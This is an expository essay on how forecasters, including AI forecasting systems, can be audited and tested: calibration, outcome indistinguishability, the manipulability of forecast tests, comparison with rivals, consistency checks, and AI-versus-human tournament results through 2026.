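In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) start from the auditor's task. They imagine a medical board checking a program's predictions of whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or simulated. If the program gives a patient a 70% chance of survival, the simulated outcome is "survived" with 70% probability. If the board cannot tell real outcomes from simulated ones, it has no evidence against the predictions.

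Formally, the board uses a test that answers 0 or 1 for each file. The predictor passes if

|P(test gives 1 on a real file) − P(test gives 1 on a simulated file)| ≤ ε

for every test in a given class. Suppose smokers make up 10% of patients and half of them survive, but the program predicts 60%. A test that gives 1 for smokers who survived will do so on 5% of real files and 6% of simulated ones. It exposes the bias if ε is less than 0.01. A group's bias therefore counts in proportion to the group's size.

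An auditor can have four levels of access:

- It sees only files and outcomes. Passing is then roughly equivalent to having no bias in any group in the collection.
- It also sees the prediction for each patient in the sample. Passing is then roughly equivalent to multicalibration.
- It can ask the program for predictions about any patient, real or invented.
- It can read the program's code.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, at the first two levels, a predictor can pass with a size proportional to the size of the tests and to 1/ε². When the auditor can query the predictor, the predictor they construct grows exponentially with 1/ε². They also prove that, under plausible assumptions about computation, no construction can avoid a steep increase in size at the top two levels. An auditor that can ask questions can use the predictor's answers to search for its mistakes, as KataGo's adversary did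 when it queried a copy of the network. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those American courts use, should be able to query the predictor rather than only see its past predictions.

Even a predictor that passes every feasible test may be far from the truth. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no fast program can tell them apart. Predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone would pass the tests, but each prediction would be off by 50 percentage points. Someone with a measurement that separates the two groups could correct every prediction. Neither the predictor nor the auditor can use a fact that is missing from the files, such as a neighbour's memory of a flooded cellar.

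### When the auditor makes the same mistakes

A language model's probabilities can go through the same audit. The simplest version treats all questions as one group. For the three models that overestimated the chance of "yes" in Spiro's study, subtracting each model's average bias would have reduced its average squared error by only 0.005 to 0.02, leaving it at 0.14 or more, still well above the human crowd's. To close more of this gap, an auditor would need to find narrower groups of questions on which a model is biased, such as questions about elections or product launches.

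A developer could ask another language model to suggest such groups. The suggestions may be useful, but a model that has never learned that old mines damage houses is unlikely to suggest houses over old mines. The audit can then finish with no bias in any reported group and this error still uncorrected.

The problem is worse if the same model also judges which answers are correct. An audit adjusts predictions to match recorded outcomes, so wrong records move the predictions towards wrong values. Zhou's judge came to accept 94% of answers when only 20% were correct. If the model had given every answer a 94% chance of being right, an audit that relied on this judge would have found no overall bias, even though the model was overconfident by 74 percentage points. If the model had correctly given 20%, the audit would have raised it to 94%.

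If the collection is missing a group, an outsider can name it, and the developer can then use recorded outcomes to correct every prediction in that group. The outsider has to do this only once per group, whereas a trader corrects one price at a time. As long as the population and the true probabilities stay the same, the limit of 1,000 corrections covers every group outsiders will ever suggest, provided each contains at least 10% of the population and its predictions are biased by at least 5 percentage points. A developer who paid $10,000 for each such group would never owe more than $10 million.

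## Can a test certify a forecaster that has no rivals?

An audit corrects the biases it finds, but an outsider still has to decide how far to trust the system's next forecast. The obvious evidence is its record, but a forecaster can build up a calibrated record without knowing anything about the events. A record is calibrated if, for example, about 300 of the 1,000 events given a 30% chance happened.

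### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Hart (2023) compare two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one. The other always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the average squared error is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict the direction of the second forecaster's error every day, so those forecasts are calibrated but not efficient relative to that observer.

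It helped her that half the days really were wet. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, asked whether a forecaster could be sure of calibration whatever the weather. They describe forecasting as a game against Nature. If the forecaster can't randomise, Nature wins, because it can work out each forecast in advance and send rain only when the forecast is 50% or lower. It then rains on every day with a forecast of 30% and on none with a forecast of 70%.

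The forecaster can escape by drawing his forecasts at random, as long as Nature has to fix each day's weather before it sees the draw. Suppose he uses only multiples of 10%. On the days when he said 40%, there have been 5 more rainy days than that forecast implied, and on the days when he said 50%, there have been 5 fewer. He now tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%:

- If it rains, the excess at 40% grows by 0.6 if he said 40%, and the shortfall at 50% shrinks by 0.5 if he said 50%.
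- If it stays dry, the excess at 40% shrinks by 0.4 if he said 40%, and the shortfall at 50% grows by 0.5 if he said 50%.

Either way, the total discrepancy grows by only 0.05 on average. This growth comes from the 10-point gap between the two forecasts, and a finer scale reduces it. The forecaster has used only his own record and a coin, with no knowledge of the weather.

*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that some strategy keeps a forecaster calibrated whatever the weather does. In the proof, a "rainmaker" chooses the weather, possibly at random. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could be calibrated by announcing the true chance of rain each day, so he has a good reply to every strategy. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem covers two-player games with opposed interests and a finite number of options. It implies that if a player has a good enough reply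 to every strategy, including random ones, he also has a single random strategy that is good enough against all of them. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know the rainmaker's strategy.

Hart shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N. For an error of 5 percentage points, N is 20, so 8,000 days, or about 22 years, are enough.

### Stricter tests

Calibration is an easy test, but Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a harder one usually doesn't solve the problem. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) restates his result: if a test of finite length passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, then a forecaster who knows nothing can probably pass it too. If the ignorant forecaster knew how Nature chose the outcomes, he could report the true probabilities and pass. By the minimax theorem, he therefore has a random strategy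 that is likely to pass however Nature chooses them.

Setting many tests at once doesn't help either. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows a countable list of calibration tests can pass them all, even if the list contains every such test a computer could run. But in that case, no computer could carry out the forecaster's strategy.

These results weaken claims that a forecaster is knowledgeable more than claims that it is efficient. If a bluffer passes a test for bias, its errors are too small for that test to detect, so an observer who relies only on the test cannot exploit them. The guarantees for logical inductors and multicalibrated predictors work in much the same way. But someone who knows tomorrow's weather could still make a lot of money betting against the bluffer, and tests of the bluffer's own record need not reveal that.

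Testing can work if the tester accepts further conditions. Colin Stewart shows that it generally does if the tester starts with beliefs about how the world might work and allows genuine experts to fail in cases those beliefs make unlikely. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which the expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. An ignorant forecaster can't manipulate this test, but it works only for processes that an expert can learn from data. An AI may be able to name such a date for predicting machine failures but not for predicting wars.

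Fortnow and Vohra construct a test that runs quickly and a way for Nature to choose outcomes such that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving very hard problems. In their working paper of the same title (2006), they show that these problems are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Through its forecasts, the forecaster has to answer a series of questions as a powerful mathematician would when convincing a sceptic of a proof. A forecaster that knows the true probabilities already has the answers, but an ignorant one has to compute them, and no known method would let even a very large AI do this in a reasonable time.

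This gives a tester some hope, because every real forecaster has limited computing power. But Fortnow and Vohra chose both the test and the outcomes to make bluffing hard, so their result doesn't show that bluffing is hard on questions about elections or house prices.

### What a rival adds

Comparing forecasters avoids much of this difficulty. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, suppose that one of two experts knows the true probabilities and the other doesn't. They prove that a simple test can identify the informed expert to any desired precision within a fixed time, even if the tester knows nothing about the true probabilities.

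A test of this kind can compare the probabilities the two experts gave to what happened. Suppose Alice correctly says 80% on each of 50 questions and Bill says 50%. If 40 of the 50 events happen, the probability Alice gave to the whole series is 1.6⁴⁰ × 0.4¹⁰ (about 15,000) times Bill's.

Bill can't escape by randomising. Suppose Alice knows that an event has probability p, and Bill says q. The ratio of his probability to hers is multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't, so the expected multiplier is

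p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1.

Since the ratio starts at 1 and can't be expected to grow, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, whatever Bill does. If his forecasts stay close to Alice's, the test may take a long time to tell them apart, but in that case his forecasts are nearly as useful as hers.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why a rival makes a difference. Suppose a coin toss each evening decides whether it will rain the next day. To a tester who sees only Bill's forecasts, this is the same as weather with a 50% chance of rain. Bill's forecast of 50% is then correct, and any test that passes truthful forecasters has to pass him. But if Alice sees the coin each evening, she forecasts 100% or 0% and is always right, so the tester can tell that Bill lacks information.

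Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, turned this into a stricter form of calibration, which they call cross-calibration. Each expert has to be calibrated given what the others said. Suppose an AI gives a 70% chance of rain on 200 days and it rains on 140 of them. On 100 of those days a rival said 90%, and it rained on 90. On the other 100 the rival said 50%, and it rained on 50. The AI is perfectly calibrated on its own, but its forecasts were 20 points too low on the first set of days and 20 points too high on the second. If a is the AI's forecast, b the rival's and y the outcome, the AI is cross-calibrated if

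E[a − y | a, b] = 0.

This is Yudkowsky's condition for epistemic efficiency, applied to an observer who knows only the two forecasts.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that an expert who knows the true probabilities will pass the test, whatever the other experts do. Ignorant experts fail for all but a "small" set of possible true probabilities. The set is small in a technical sense that doesn't guarantee such cases are unlikely. They also prove that several ignorant experts can't all manipulate a similar test at once, even when no informed expert takes part, but that test fails some genuine experts.

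### When the rivals are no help

Al-Najjar and Weinstein assume that somebody knows the truth. *On comparison of expert* (2017) notes that people who consult weather, financial or medical forecasters often get conflicting opinions, and proposes that a tester should decide which expert is better informed. But the better-informed expert may still be badly wrong. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 50%. After 100 questions, the first will typically have given the outcomes more than a million times the probability that the second did, so the comparison strongly favours the first even though its forecasts were all 30 points too low.

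Rivals are also little help if they share the AI's errors. Suppose three other models have never learned that old mines damage houses. Their forecasts won't single out the houses over old mines, so the AI's error on those houses can stay hidden in its average. Spiro's study found that models from different companies share many of their errors, so they may add much less to a test than the same number of models with independent errors would. Human experts and market prices are better rivals where they are available.

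### How many questions does an observer need?

An observer without a rival forecaster can still try to predict the AI's errors himself. Suppose he suspects that events to which an AI gives a 50% chance really happen 55% of the time. To check this on independent questions, he needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d²

of them, where p is the forecast and d the suspected bias. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives him an 80% chance of detecting the bias if it exists. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, n is 7.84 × 0.25/0.0025, or 784. A bias of 1 point would take 19,600 questions.

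Real questions are rarely independent. If they come in groups of eight about the same election and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.5, each group counts as about 1.8 independent questions, and the observer needs about 3,500 questions in total. He also has to choose the bias he is looking for before he sees the results, because if he tests 20 categories of questions and the AI is unbiased in all of them, he should expect one false alarm.

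*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes how forecasting companies give their systems snapshots of old data and have them predict events that have since happened. An auditor could collect 784 forecasts this way without waiting for new results, and an AI can answer questions much faster than people can. The test works only if neither the snapshots nor the AI's training data reveal the outcomes.

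Passing the test would show that a bias of 5 points is unlikely in the kind of question the observer chose, but it wouldn't certify the AI in general. A surveyor who doubts the AI's valuations of houses over old mines would need a separate sample of those houses, and there may not be 784 sales to examine.

### Contradictions a trader could exploit

Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. If an AI gives each of two opposing candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it a 60-cent contract on each that pays $1 if that candidate wins. She collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so she makes at least 20 cents whoever wins, without needing to know which forecast is wrong.

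Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this kind of check in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), for tasks where people can't judge the answers directly. In their tests, a very strong chess program sometimes gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, which is impossible for a record.

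Paleka and other colleagues extended the method in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They generated logically related questions automatically and measured each contradiction by the profit an arbitrageur could make from it. Models with fewer contradictions also tended to forecast more accurately. This makes consistency a useful sign of quality before the results are known, but the relationship may weaken if developers train their models to pass the checks.

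More recent evidence suggests that AI agents don't always act on their own forecasts. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing agents, had 56 AI agents bet on the football World Cup through the prediction market Polymarket. It reports that 24% of the bets went against the outcome that the agent's own reasoning most supported. Across 103 matches, 68% of the agents would have made more money by sizing their bets according to their stated probabilities.

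However, the 24% does not measure contradiction, because an agent that gives a team a 60% chance of winning should still bet against it if the contract costs 75 cents. The 68% is more informative because it compares the agents' profits with what they would have earned by betting on their own probabilities, but it comes from a single tournament. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen also writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that forecasting agents still sometimes misapply probability.

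A consistency check can show that a forecaster is inefficient, but passing it doesn't prove that the forecaster is efficient. Suppose the check is whether the chances given to the two candidates in a race add up to 100%. An AI that gives every candidate in every two-way race a 50% chance always passes. A model that gives two opponents 60% each fails, but it can pass by changing both forecasts to 50%, without learning anything about the election.

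### AI forecasters against people

By late 2026, AI systems were close enough to the best human forecasters for comparisons between the two to be informative. Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which a team of ten AI forecasting bots competes against a team of ten "Pros", people it selects for their forecasting records. The organisers choose the bots by their results on separate questions and hide the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

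On a yes-or-no question where the answer is yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability/Pros' probability).

A negative average means the Pros were more accurate. Metaculus published the scores up to spring 2026, and Wilson (2026) added the summer scores in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Did the Pros win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
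| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means the Pros gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher, in relative terms, than the bots did. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of 1%. In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

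These results don't establish that the teams are equally good. The spring comparison used only 99 questions, and its margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37. A test of 99 forecasts of 50% could reliably detect only a bias of about 14 points or more. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The Pros did better on ordinary yes-or-no questions and the bots did better on numerical ones, though there were few questions of each type.

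In September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Telling the Future, published while that Cup was still under way, describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. The Cup shows that an AI can outscore nearly everyone who enters, but the losers may still have had information that would have improved the winner's forecasts.

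ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system by Cassi AI was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

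However, the human forecasts date from July 2024. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that systems that keep improving are being compared with a fixed set of human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

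### AI forecasters against market prices

The market questions on ForecastBench come with a price, or a crowd forecast that serves as one. Many systems see it in their instructions, so they can earn a respectable score by repeating it. The superforecasters saw it too. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of more than 420,000 forecasts, Dominus (2026) calculated that repeating the price scores about 71 on an index where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

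Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecasters, because it uses the market price on the day their forecasts were due, while the price in their instructions was ten days older. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by repeating the older price.

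Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the market in tests without the correction. Dominus argues that judging these two separately is fair because others had singled them out before the analysis. But the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions.

Some AI systems also appear to have made money by betting against market prices. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's AI had earned 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. With many traders betting, luck could explain much of one trader's large gain. If the profits do reflect skill, they show that Kalshi's prices were inefficient relative to the AI. The AI may still not have been efficient relative to the market, because a trader can profit from the market's errors while making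 other errors that the market could have corrected.

### Does a second opinion still help?

A more direct test is to combine the AI's forecasts with somebody else's and see whether accuracy improves. Let a be the AI's forecast, m the experts' or the market's, and y the outcome. Suppose an observer moves the AI's forecast a fraction w of the way towards m. Its average squared error becomes

E(a − y)² + 2w·E[(a − y)(m − a)] + w²·E(m − a)².

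If the AI is efficient relative to someone who knows both forecasts, its error averages zero whatever a and m are, so the middle term is zero and any move towards m makes the forecast worse. If some combination of a and m is reliably better than a on new questions, the AI is not efficient relative to the people or market that supplied m.

Setting w to 1 gives a condition that an observer can check from the scores alone:

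E(m − y)² = E(a − y)² + E(m − a)².

If the AI is efficient, the experts' average squared error must exceed the AI's by the average squared difference between the experts' forecasts and the AI's. If those forecasts typically differ by about 10 percentage points, the AI's average squared error must be about 0.01 lower.

Matching experts' accuracy is therefore evidence against an AI's efficiency, unless the AI and the experts make identical forecasts. Suppose both have an average squared error of 0.10, and the average squared difference between their forecasts is 0.02. Averaging their forecasts gives an error of 0.10 − 0.02/4, or 0.095, so each side could improve by using the other's forecasts.

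The same reasoning applies to Metaculus's logarithmic score. The margin of error in spring 2026 implies that the difference between the bots' and the Pros' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. With differences of that size, averaging the two teams' probabilities could score up to 0.4 points above the midpoint of their scores. In the summer the midpoint was only 0.13 points below the Pros' score, so an average could have beaten both teams if their forecasts still differed that much. This is an estimate from published totals, and such a small gain would be hard to confirm on a few hundred questions. But if the bots have really drawn level with the Pros, they are not yet efficient relative to them.

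ForecastBench's organisers ran weaker systems, their own baseline models, twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Dominus found that seeing the price improved the result in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of about 16 points. The models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still less than they would have scored by repeating the price. They were less efficient than the market and didn't make full use of its price when they saw it.

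The strongest systems search for information and combine several models, so they may gain much less from being combined with a market price. To find out, an organiser would have to record each system's forecast before showing it the price, then test on later questions whether combining the two beats the system's forecast alone. If the system has already seen the price, we can't tell from its success how well it would forecast where no market exists.

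An AI could pass this test on one kind of question and fail it on another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) rates AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if a particular party won. The institute's experts, who were preparing a new test, thought AIs were still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.
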